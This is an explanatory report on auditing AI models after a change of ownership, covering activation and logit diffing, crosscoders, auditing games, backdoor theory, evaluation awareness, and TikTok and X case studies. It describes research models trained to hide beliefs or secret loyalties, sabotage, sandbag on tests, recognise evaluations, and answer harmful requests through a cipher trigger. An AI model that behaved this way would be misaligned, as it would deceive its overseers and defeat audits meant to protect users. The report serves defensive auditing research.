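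The travel articles came from the failed experiment, in which a Gemma model had been trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Both methods detected side effects of the training, which were shorter and sometimes repetitive answers, but neither detected the assumption. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal it. Even when Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of those from both versions, fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the versions.

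The assumption did appear in answers to questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" An investigator who already suspected it could have written similar questions and probably found it. A general search would need far more prompts on which a user's sex affects the answer, or access to the model's internal activity.

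## Comparing the two versions from the inside

An investigator who has only the model's text output must ask a question that brings out the changed behaviour, which is partly why Kempf and colleagues' search missed the assumption that users were women. Choosing the right questions matters less with access to both sets of weights, because the investigator can give both versions the same ordinary text, compare their computations as they process it, and then alter those computations to see how the answers change.

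### Why subtracting the weights is not enough

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows whether the model changed, in which layers and by how much. It does not show how the change affects the model's behaviour, because each weight's effect depends on other weights. Suppose one weight triples a number and the next doubles the result. If the two weights swap values, the subtraction gives −1 and +1, but the output is still six times the input. In a real model with billions of weights, a tiny change to some weights can affect the output more than a large change to others.

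Activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while reading, are easier to interpret than weights because they belong to a particular piece of text. A model processes text in a series of layers and keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each token. Each layer adds to the values in the list, and the model calculates its logits from the final values. Many concepts correspond roughly to a pattern in these numbers, so a new pattern can show what a model has learned.

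### Reading the difference in activations

Researchers measure how well a comparison method works by training test models to behave in a chosen way and checking whether the method finds the change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used 33 test models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six had trained on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and six played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word. The remaining model had come to prefer cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

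Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs the original and retrained versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the retraining. It records the activations h in the middle layer and averages the difference at each position j:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{new}}(x_n)-h_j^{\text{old}}(x_n)\right)$$

Averaging over N texts removes most of what is specific to any one of them and leaves whatever the retraining added everywhere. The investigator can then interpret the average in three ways:

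- The logit lens treats the difference as if it came from the last layer and calculates which tokens it would make more likely. If the difference adds 0.6 to one number, and the logit for "cake" is twice that number, the logit for "cake" rises by 1.2.
- Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and records which token the model produces.
- Steering adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the retrained model writes, which exaggerates what it learned.

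The cat-loving model's training examples contained only numbers, so inspecting them would not have revealed its preference for cats. But when Minder and colleagues steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The researchers then gave these results to an auditing agent, a GPT-5 model that had to work out the aim of the retraining. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions. Another model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5.

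| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Found the broad aim (grade 2 or more) | Found specific details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Text only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The ADL results clearly helped, but a grade of 2 doesn't require much. For the models with false facts, naming the subject was enough. For a shopping assistant, that would be like discovering that someone had retrained it on kettles, but not whose kettles it now recommends.

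Readers also have to interpret lists of tokens themselves. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) convert the differences into sentences instead. In their tool, one model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, so a description scores well only if it preserves the content. The tool identified the secret word for most of the word-hiding models they tested, which had 7 to 70 billion weights. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the retrained model did not have to write anything. On models trained on bad advice, the tool did better than a text-only method but worse than the best comparison methods.

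### The warning about narrow training

Minder and colleagues warn that their test models probably make the test too easy. Each model's training examples all shared a subject, so the model could improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time, even when processing unrelated text. To check this explanation, they took the part of the retrained model's activations that lay along the average difference between the two models and replaced it with the original model's values. Predictions on the training documents got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of them, which suggests that the models had overfitted.

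The traces also faded when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training. Adding one web text for every ten training documents weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less firmly when unrelated text was mixed in. The broad retraining that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

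If a licensee retrains a model using only examples about its own products, the traces might be as clear as those in the experiment. Mixing in general conversations, perhaps just to preserve the model's other abilities, would probably make the traces much weaker. The success rate in many real handovers is therefore likely to be lower than 91%.

### Counting the words that became more likely

Retraining can make a word more likely without making it likely enough to appear in an answer. After training on cake recipes, a model might give "cake" a higher logit than before in the middle of a sentence about football but still almost never write it there. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for these small rises.

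Both versions read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, the software subtracts every token's old logit from its new one and lists the 100 tokens that rose most. It then ranks each token v by how often it made the list:

$$s(v)=\sum_{n=1}^{1000}\ \sum_{t=1}^{30}\mathbf{1}\{v\text{ is in the top 100 at position }t\text{ of text }n\}$$

The hardest test used a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI systems rate answers, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes with chocolate get higher ratings. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" made the list at 12.5% of positions, and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another belief, at 14.9%. A token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 would make the list by chance at only about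 0.08% of positions.

A word can appear often without relating to any of the model's beliefs. "For" made the list at 7.7% of positions, slightly more often than "copper", which does relate to one. Kocher and colleagues also matched the tokens against beliefs they already knew. An auditor without that list of beliefs would have seen the names of several metals and might not have guessed the belief that answers should quote atomic numbers.

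The results also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up the names of colours, which relate to a belief about Spanish answers, and mathematics problems brought up "odds". An auditor investigating a shopping assistant should therefore include product reviews and customers' questions as well as general web pages.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on versions of a small Qwen model that had learned the false facts about cakes. Some versions had also trained on unrelated text, up to twice as much as the cake text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every mixture and helped an auditing agent more. But they ran ADL with the logit lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope, so the comparison may exaggerate Diff Mining's advantage.

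When a model has learned several things at once, Diff Mining can also group tokens that become more likely in the same places. On a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python code, it produced separate groups for baking and programming. A third group was almost entirely capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. A clue like this could help an investigator recognise the documents if they later turned up in a company's records.

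A related technique, logit diff amplification, makes rare changes visible by adding a multiple of the difference between the two versions' logits to those of the retrained version as it writes. Suppose retraining raised a product's logit by 1 relative to the alternatives, and the retrained model now names the product 1% of the time. Adding four times the difference would raise that to about 36%. Kocher and colleagues point out that too much amplification makes the text incoherent. Amplified answers also do not show how often customers would see the behaviour.

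### A shared dictionary for both versions

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that breaks a model's activity into recognisable features, normally works on one model. A crosscoder builds a single dictionary of features for two. It reads both versions' activations for the same token, describes them with a small set of active features, and then tries to reconstruct each version's activations from that one description. Each feature has a separate pattern of numbers, d, for each version. The relative size of the two patterns shows which version uses the feature more:

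$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert}$$

An R of 0.5 means both versions use the feature equally. If the sizes are 1 and 9, R is 0.1, so the feature belongs mainly to the retrained version.

Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow changes. They can use only a limited number of features at a time, and they are trained to reconstruct all the activations. Features that both versions use constantly reduce the reconstruction error most, so training favours them over features that capture a small change that matters only occasionally.

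*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) makes three changes to correct this. It adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two versions' activations. It sets aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and uses only the other 80% to explain the difference. It also has each version answer 100,000 prompts, then runs both versions over all the answers, which concentrates the training on text where the versions are likely to differ.

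The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with planted behaviours. The paper's abstract gives their sizes as 1 to 9 billion weights, although the models it names have 7 to 9 billion. For each model, they picked three features from the extreme end of the scale and checked whether steering with them changed the expected behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder found a working feature in all ten models. One older type of crosscoder succeeded on six, and another on either four or five, as the paper gives both numbers.

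Steering provides evidence that a feature causes a behaviour, not just that the two are correlated. The original version of the cake model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed with the claim when Kassem and colleagues strengthened the feature they had found. In the models trained on bad advice, they found one feature that increased harmful answers and another that controlled refusals. Strengthening the second made the models refuse harmless requests, and weakening it made them comply with harmful ones. An investigator looking only for bad advice might have missed this effect on refusals.

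However, the researchers knew what they had planted, which made it easier to recognise the right feature. They also included the retraining data in the crosscoder's training by default. An outside auditor would rarely have that data, though a check without it gave similar results.

A feature that appears in only one version can also be misleading. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, explain that retraining can change the pattern a model uses for a concept it already had. A crosscoder may then identify an old concept as new. The researchers recommend treating such features as hypotheses.

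### Telling a harmful change from a harmless one

Kassem and colleagues checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. All the non-shared features had values between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference. But two versions of a model that has changed hands will often differ for innocent reasons, and a test on identical copies cannot show how well a method handles those differences.

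Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used a harder control. They retrained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to have five hidden behaviours, each triggered only by certain prompts. One version brought up whales whenever somebody asked about classical music. For each behaviour, they also trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. Two results that had looked like successful detections also appeared in the controls.

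The same thing could easily happen after a handover. If a retailer retrained an assistant on ordinary customer-service conversations, "kettle" might rise in the list even though the assistant still recommended every brand fairly. Where possible, the auditor should retrain a copy of the old model on similar but neutral conversations and compare it with the retailer's version. If they can't, they can ask both versions about kettles from several companies and count the recommendations.

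Petrowitsch and colleagues also interpreted the differences between the old and new weights. They subtracted the old values from the new for the weights through which each layer adds to the list of activations, and extracted the main directions of change. Using an average over ordinary text, they estimated which tokens a small push in each direction would eventually make more likely. In 11 of 12 settings, at least one direction's list of tokens had a word for the planted behaviour in its first ten.

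That score depended on knowing which word to look for. The method produces 16 lists of tokens for every layer, and an auditor who didn't know the word would have to read them all or give them to a language model. None of the methods tested, including those that compare activations or logits, worked in every case.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the investigator needs | Text to process | Largest test model (weights) | Main weakness |
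|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | Both sets of weights, with the same architecture | 10,000 texts, 5 tokens each | 32 billion | Traces fade when the retraining data is mixed |
| Diff Mining | Every token's logit from both versions, with the same vocabulary | 1,000 texts, 30 tokens each | 70 billion | Produces words, not descriptions of behaviour |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Both sets of weights and the means to train a crosscoder | About 200 million tokens | 9 billion | Far more computation |
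| Translated weight differences | Both sets of weights, with the same architecture | None, once someone has made the translation tool for the original model | 4 billion | Many lists to read |
| Descriptions in sentences | Both sets of weights and a description tool trained for the original | A few tokens | 70 billion | Weaker on models trained on bad advice |

Diff Mining is a sensible place to start because it processes only 30,000 tokens, several thousand times fewer than Delta-Crosscoder, and does not require the investigator to look inside the model. In principle, a company could keep its weights private and supply only the logits. An ordinary endpoint would not be enough, because it returns logprobs for only a few top-ranked tokens, and the tokens whose logits rose between versions may rank thousands of places lower.

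An investigator can use the words ADL finds to choose questions to put to both versions. Delta-Crosscoder is more useful later, when the investigator has found a changed behaviour and wants to know what inside the model produces it. On models trained on false facts or bad advice, its results were about as informative as ADL's, and both methods identified the hidden word. ADL did better on the cat-loving model, perhaps because its agent could ask follow-up questions.

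All these methods examine the model but not the service built around it, so they would find nothing if the new owner had changed only the system prompt, the filters or the document store. They also require the old version of the model.

### Larger models, broader retraining and different architectures

The largest test model in these studies had 70 billion weights, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek-R1. Outsiders rarely get the weights of the leading commercial models, so independent evidence on those models is lacking. Developers can run such comparisons themselves, and Kocher and colleagues cite a section on logit diff amplification in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A buyer or regulator would need access to both versions to do the same.

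Broad retraining is the more serious gap, because many real changes of control involve it. Microsoft retrained DeepSeek-R1 on hundreds of thousands of examples covering many subjects, a much broader set than 40,000 documents about cakes. Researchers could use the original and retrained models to test whether these methods identify what Microsoft changed.

One encouraging result comes from a real model. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These tokens correctly indicated that the model now writes out its reasoning, but anyone who read a few of its answers would have noticed the same thing. It is much less clear whether the method would detect a slight preference for one company's products among thousands of other changes.

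If the new owner replaces the model with one of a different architecture, the two sets of activations may differ in length, which would make it impossible to subtract one from the other. Diff Mining as published also needs both models to share a vocabulary. Crosscoders are more flexible because they can process each model's activations separately, and Barez and colleagues cite several studies that used them on different architectures. Kassem and colleagues report that one variant isolated large and stable differences between independently trained models. A small commercial bias would be harder to find because two unrelated models differ in so many other ways. Comparing their answers on the relevant subjects would probably be quicker.

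## Searching for a change that has been concealed

A test can miss a small change by accident, but the search is much harder if the new owner wants to hide the change. The changed behaviour might appear in only a tiny share of ordinary conversations. It might depend on a trigger, such as a particular phrase or kind of user. Or it might disappear whenever a conversation looks like a test. Asking more questions works well for finding rare behaviour, but it does little against a trigger nobody can guess and may be useless if the model detects the test.

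### How many prompts a rare behaviour takes

If a behaviour appears on a share p of prompts and an investigator sends n prompts chosen at random, the chance of never seeing it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour appears on 1 prompt in 1,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss it 37% of the time and a test of 3,000 prompts 5% of the time.

An investigator who tests the right subject needs far fewer prompts. Suppose a shopping assistant misleads customers on one in five questions about returning faulty goods, and one in 200 of the questions it receives is about that. It then misleads customers on 1 in 1,000 questions overall, so a random sample would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of getting at least one misleading answer. If the investigator asked only about returning faulty goods, 14 prompts would be enough.

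This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the behaviour when it appears. If they notice it only half the time, 3,000 prompts leave a 22% chance of missing it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe an automated auditor that collected evidence and then lost it. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. The auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

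He got all five right. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three sabotaging models. It had scored most of the incriminating conversations correctly, but averaging those scores with thousands of others hid the sabotage. It is therefore worth reading the most suspicious answers one by one before calculating averages. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic was testing its own procedure on models that nobody had trained to hide what they were doing.

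### Why sampling fails for a trigger

The p in the formula is the rate at which the behaviour appears on the investigator's prompts, which may be very different from the rate among customers. If the trigger is a phrase the investigator would never type, p is zero and they will miss the behaviour however many prompts they send. Testing all 10²⁰ possible five-word phrases from a 10,000-word vocabulary would take about 270 billion years at a million prompts a day. The malicious event-stream code had this kind of trigger, since it did nothing outside one Bitcoin wallet.

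Some triggers are easier to guess because they relate to what the new party wants. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to favour one politician, but only with users who held certain views. They tried five ways of drawing out the loyalty through prompts and answers, collecting 30 answers for each combination of model, method and level of prior knowledge. Auditors who did not know which politician the model favoured never found the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of user would set it off. Auditors who knew the politician found it in up to 17% of answers, though in many combinations they still found nothing. The same tests produced no false alarms on the original models.

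After a sale, the investigator at least has an obvious candidate for the beneficiary, the new owner. But strongly leading questions can produce the expected answer from a model with no concealed change. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the circumstances got loyal-looking answers from the smallest original model 70% of the time.

Lamerton and Roger dealt with this by asking the same questions about four other politicians. On the middle-sized model, the simple questioning methods produced loyal answers 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for the others. An investigator can make the same comparison by asking about the new owner and its competitors.

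### Auditing games

Researchers test auditors by running auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found it. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders, which need access to the model's internal activity, could recover it.

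Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a replay of this game with AI auditors. A single auditor found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many auditors raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key. In one run, the internal activity suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the auditor confirmed this by questioning the model. Anthropic had developed its auditors on the same game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

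AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights for each of 14 behaviours, such as subtle self-promotion or a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

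With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied passages, which the suspect model continued as plain text. Tools for reading internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best text-based ones. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, averaging 51.3% across the tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real concealed change would resemble.

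In one of the 14 behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Auditors rarely found this through chat. Another tool made the model write the user's messages as well as its own, and the model began to invent users who worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A model can sometimes reveal what triggers a hidden behaviour, but the investigator needs control over the exact layout of the prompt, which many endpoints do not give.

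Auditors sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. A tool's summaries described this accurately, but the auditors mistook it for a tendency to flatter the user. Another tool adjusted the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it did not have. Auditors who used that tool succeeded only 22.3% of the time.

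A regulator examining a single suspect model would probably succeed less often than the AuditBench results suggest. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the main results include no false-alarm rate, and a regulator could hardly publish ten guesses about what a model had been trained to do. However, none of the tools compared the suspect model with the original Llama, and an investigator who had saved the old weights could make that comparison.

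### Auditing the retraining itself

When a licensee retrains a model on the supplier's platform, the supplier holds the old version, the new version and the training examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an AI auditor with access to all three could detect harmful retraining. They used five harmless retraining jobs and eight attacks, mostly meant to weaken a model's safeguards without alerting the usual content filters. The auditor examined each job 20 times, giving it a risk score from 0 to 10 each time. They then set the threshold so that about 1% of the audits of harmless jobs raised an alarm.

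| What the auditor could use | Harmful retraining detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both versions | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training examples | 23.1% |
| Questions to both versions and the training examples | 20.3% |
| All six tools | 56.2% |

Questions alone were almost useless because several attacks worked only in a particular form of conversation. One model answered harmful requests only if the user wrote them in a cipher. An auditor who could read the training examples worked out the cipher, used it to ask both versions of the model a harmful question and decoded the new version's answer. The full set of tools also included automatic summaries of all the examples, which helped auditors find a few harmful ones among many harmless ones.

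Having another auditor review the findings of ten audits also improved detection, from 5.6% of the attacks for a single audit to 49.4%, with no false alarms in either case. The audits used only questions and training examples.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones when few jobs are harmful. Suppose a supplier hosts 10,000 retraining jobs and 100 are harmful. The auditor with all six tools would flag about 56 of the harmful jobs and 99 of the harmless ones, so nearly two thirds of its alarms would be false. The 1% figure is imprecise because it rests on 100 audits of only five harmless jobs. Some of the false alarms had a real basis, since harmless retraining can weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

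Lamerton and Roger also found that training records revealed more than questions did. They mixed their planted examples into ordinary conversations and had a language model rate how concerning each of 100 random items was. When about one item in eight was planted, five of the seven items given the highest rating were planted. When about one in 32 was planted, one of the three items given the highest rating was. These counts are very small, but even one planted example would give an investigator something specific to test.

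Training records are less useful when the examples look innocent. Egler and colleagues' auditor did worst on a model that had picked up bad behaviour from another model through retraining only on sequences of numbers. The party that made the change may also leave incriminating examples out of the records. An auditor with enough computing power could check for this by repeating the retraining from the records and comparing the result with the model in use.

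### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, some hidden mechanisms cannot be detected by any practical test. Its theorems concern classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. A backdoor lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by altering an input very slightly.

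Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ one with a backdoor. A test D examines a classifier and returns 1 if it reports a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right|\le\varepsilon(\lambda)$$

Here λ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and ε shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as λ grows. The first probability is the test's power and the second is its false-alarm rate. If they are practically equal, the test is no better than guessing. "Efficient" rules out tests whose running time grows too quickly with the size of the problem, such as one that tries every possible key.

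The result has two versions. In the black-box version, the investigator can send inputs to the original classifier and the altered one but cannot look inside either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can add a backdoor to any classifier so that it is infeasible to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures.

In the white-box version, the investigator cannot tell whether the classifier has a backdoor, even with the complete classifier and its training data. The proof of this covers only certain simple training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer. It assumes that some mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

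The black-box theorem is a good reason not to treat a clean set of answers from a current language model as proof that it has no backdoor. The white-box theorem does not cover how developers train these models, so it does not show that inspecting their weights is pointless.

Neither theorem helps an owner who wants to influence ordinary customers. An undetectable backdoor must leave the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs practically unchanged, or ordinary tests would reveal it. A shopping assistant that steers the public towards its owner's kettles must do so in conversations with people who have no secret key, so an investigator without the key can test for it by having similar conversations.

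A saved hash would still show that the new owner had altered the weights, even if nobody could find out what the alteration did. If the owner admits to retraining the model, an outsider could in principle verify each step of the training. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the outsider would also have to supply or check the random numbers used, and that the proofs would take far more computation than the training.

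*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on how well an attacker can hide a backdoor that a model learns only from labelled training examples, as most backdoors in language model research are. If the training process can teach the model when to react, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by the same process. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights supported this.

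To use Kaneko's result, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and finding the first one may be the hardest part. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have found some triggers and want to block the rest.

### When the model recognises a test

Language models can often recognise tests without anyone setting out to teach them, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about every transcript, then scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did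 better than its predecessors.

Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, which does not show that models think about tests unprompted or act differently in them. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study of reasoning models in which a model's remark that it was being tested made little difference to what it did. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A small effect in ordinary models would not rule out a larger one after a handover, because a new owner could train a model to behave differently under test.

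*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute tried to catch models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. The auditors received five models, of which two were sandbagging and three were harmless but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

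They did slightly better when they could train the models, classifying two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. The method also needs questions with correct answers, so it is poorly suited to detecting a change in opinions or recommendations.

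An investigator can make a test harder to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists recall of well-known benchmarks as one way models identify tests, which is a good reason to keep some questions secret. As its title indicates, larger models rely more on context than on format, so rewording an exam question may be less effective than basing the test on a real customer's conversation.

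Before using the test questions, the investigator can check whether they are realistic by mixing them with real conversations and asking several models to pick out the tests. If the models do little better than chance, the questions are probably realistic enough. The investigator should also send the questions through ordinary accounts.

Investigators can also discard any conversation in which the model seems to have noticed the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 automated audits per model, scored only after removing conversations that a judge had marked as showing such recognition. However, a judge who reads text cannot detect recognition that the model does not express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models studied, simple classifiers trained on internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones with an AUC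 above 0.7. Investigators should therefore report how many conversations they discarded and whether the model behaved better in those than in the rest, which would be evidence that it treats tests differently.

An investigator with access to the weights can try to stop the model from recognising that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently under test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The old version should receive the same adjustment, because the adjustment itself may change the answers. Diff Mining and comparisons of activation differences avoid part of the problem because they can use ordinary web pages, which don't look like an audit, but they may miss a behaviour tied to a rare trigger.

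## Deciding whether the new controlling party caused the change

On 22 January 2026, control of TikTok's service in the United States passed to a joint venture. Within days, posts about several political subjects had almost stopped appearing and users were accusing the new owners of censorship, though that was probably not the cause. TikTok's algorithm chooses which videos each user sees, whereas a chatbot writes answers, but deciding who or what caused a change is much the same problem for both.

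### The TikTok joint venture

The cloud company Oracle, the private-equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, kept 19.9%, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported from an internal memo that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors were to hold nearly a third.

These shares do not show who controls what users see. The joint venture decides what to remove, and it promised to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. But ByteDance seems to have kept ownership of the underlying algorithm and licensed it to the venture on undisclosed terms (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*). According to *The TikTok saga* (Sifaoui, 2026), Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change it on its own or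 block updates that come from ByteDance's technology. A change in recommendations could therefore come from the venture's moderators, from the retraining or from ByteDance.

Some TikTok users said they could not post criticism of President Trump or of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, or that nobody saw such posts. Others said that TikTok was hiding videos about Alex Pretti, a protester shot dead in Minneapolis, that their feeds contained far less politics, or that private messages containing the word "Epstein" would not send. Many blamed Oracle's Larry Ellison, an ally of Trump. TikTok said it had not changed the algorithm since the investors took over, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

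In *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026), Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven co-authors examined the claims of censorship. They counted public posts containing certain keywords from 1 to 29 January and totalled their views. Some keywords were political, such as "ice", "trump" and "epstein", and others were not, such as "recipe" and "oscar". They found no large drop when the ownership changed. On 25 January, posts on every subject fell almost to zero, and posts about ICE and the Minneapolis shootings recovered about a day later. Total views also plunged and then began to recover.

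TikTok blamed a server outage. The timing fits, because a winter storm was cutting off power around Ashburn, Virginia, where Oracle has three data centres. A censor would have little reason to block recipes, so an outage explains the drop much better than political bias does. If the fault was in one of Oracle's data centres, a part-owner's equipment caused the drop without anyone deciding to censor users.

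Guinaudeau and colleagues could not rule out subtler changes. TikTok might have hidden a small number of posts, or held back anti-Trump posts while promoting enough pro-Trump ones to keep the totals steady. The researchers had no access to private messages or individual users' feeds, so they could not directly test the claim that feeds contained less politics. They also warn that false accusations can encourage real misconduct, because a company that expects blame whatever it does has less reason to avoid it.

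### Later audits of TikTok

Two other audits collected more detailed data, but neither compared the same accounts before and after the handover. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, followed 67 political accounts from 3 to 28 April and recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour. When they treated each hourly reading as a separate observation, they found that on both Trump and Israel and Palestine, one side's videos reached significantly more people relative to the accounts' followers, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The gap disappeared when they compared accounts instead of readings.

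Two readings of the same video an hour apart are almost identical, so the second adds very little information. If there are n readings in total, m readings per video and a correlation of ρ between readings of the same video, the number of independent observations is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The audit had 173,050 hourly readings on the relevant subjects, about 184 per video. Readings of the same video had a correlation of 0.98, so the full set carried only about as much information as 960 independent observations, and the videos came from just a few dozen accounts. To check how often each test would report a false difference, Ibrahim and Girmay randomly assigned the accounts to political sides 3,000 times, which removed any real difference between the sides. The test on hourly readings still reported a difference 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the test on accounts.

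The account-level result does not rule out a fairly large bias. The data are compatible with a randomly chosen pro-Trump account having greater reach than a randomly chosen anti-Trump account up to about 75% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The readings also began in April, so they cannot show whether anything changed in January.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, came closer to testing the feed itself. They built automated accounts that watched and liked videos on an assigned subject, then recorded what TikTok recommended. They ran 64 accounts in September 2025 and four more in January 2026. The four January accounts engaged with both sides of US politics, while each September account with a political subject favoured one side. Any difference between the two dates could therefore come from the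 accounts. Rerunning some of the September accounts in February would have provided a direct before-and-after test, but the researchers were not studying the handover.

### Hate speech on X after its sale

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, on 27 October 2022. In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) compared English-language posts from before and after the purchase, covering January 2022 to June 2023. They collected posts containing terms common in hate speech and used Google's Perspective software to remove those that were probably not toxic. In samples of 100 posts checked by hand, 44 were clearly harmful before this filtering and 91 after it. As a baseline, they also collected posts containing the ordinary words "thing", "any" and "tell".

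The estimated number of hateful posts in the sample rose by about 50%, from 2,179 a week to 3,246, while ordinary posts rose by 8%. If hateful posts had also risen by 8%, they would have reached about 2,350 a week, so general growth explains little of the increase.

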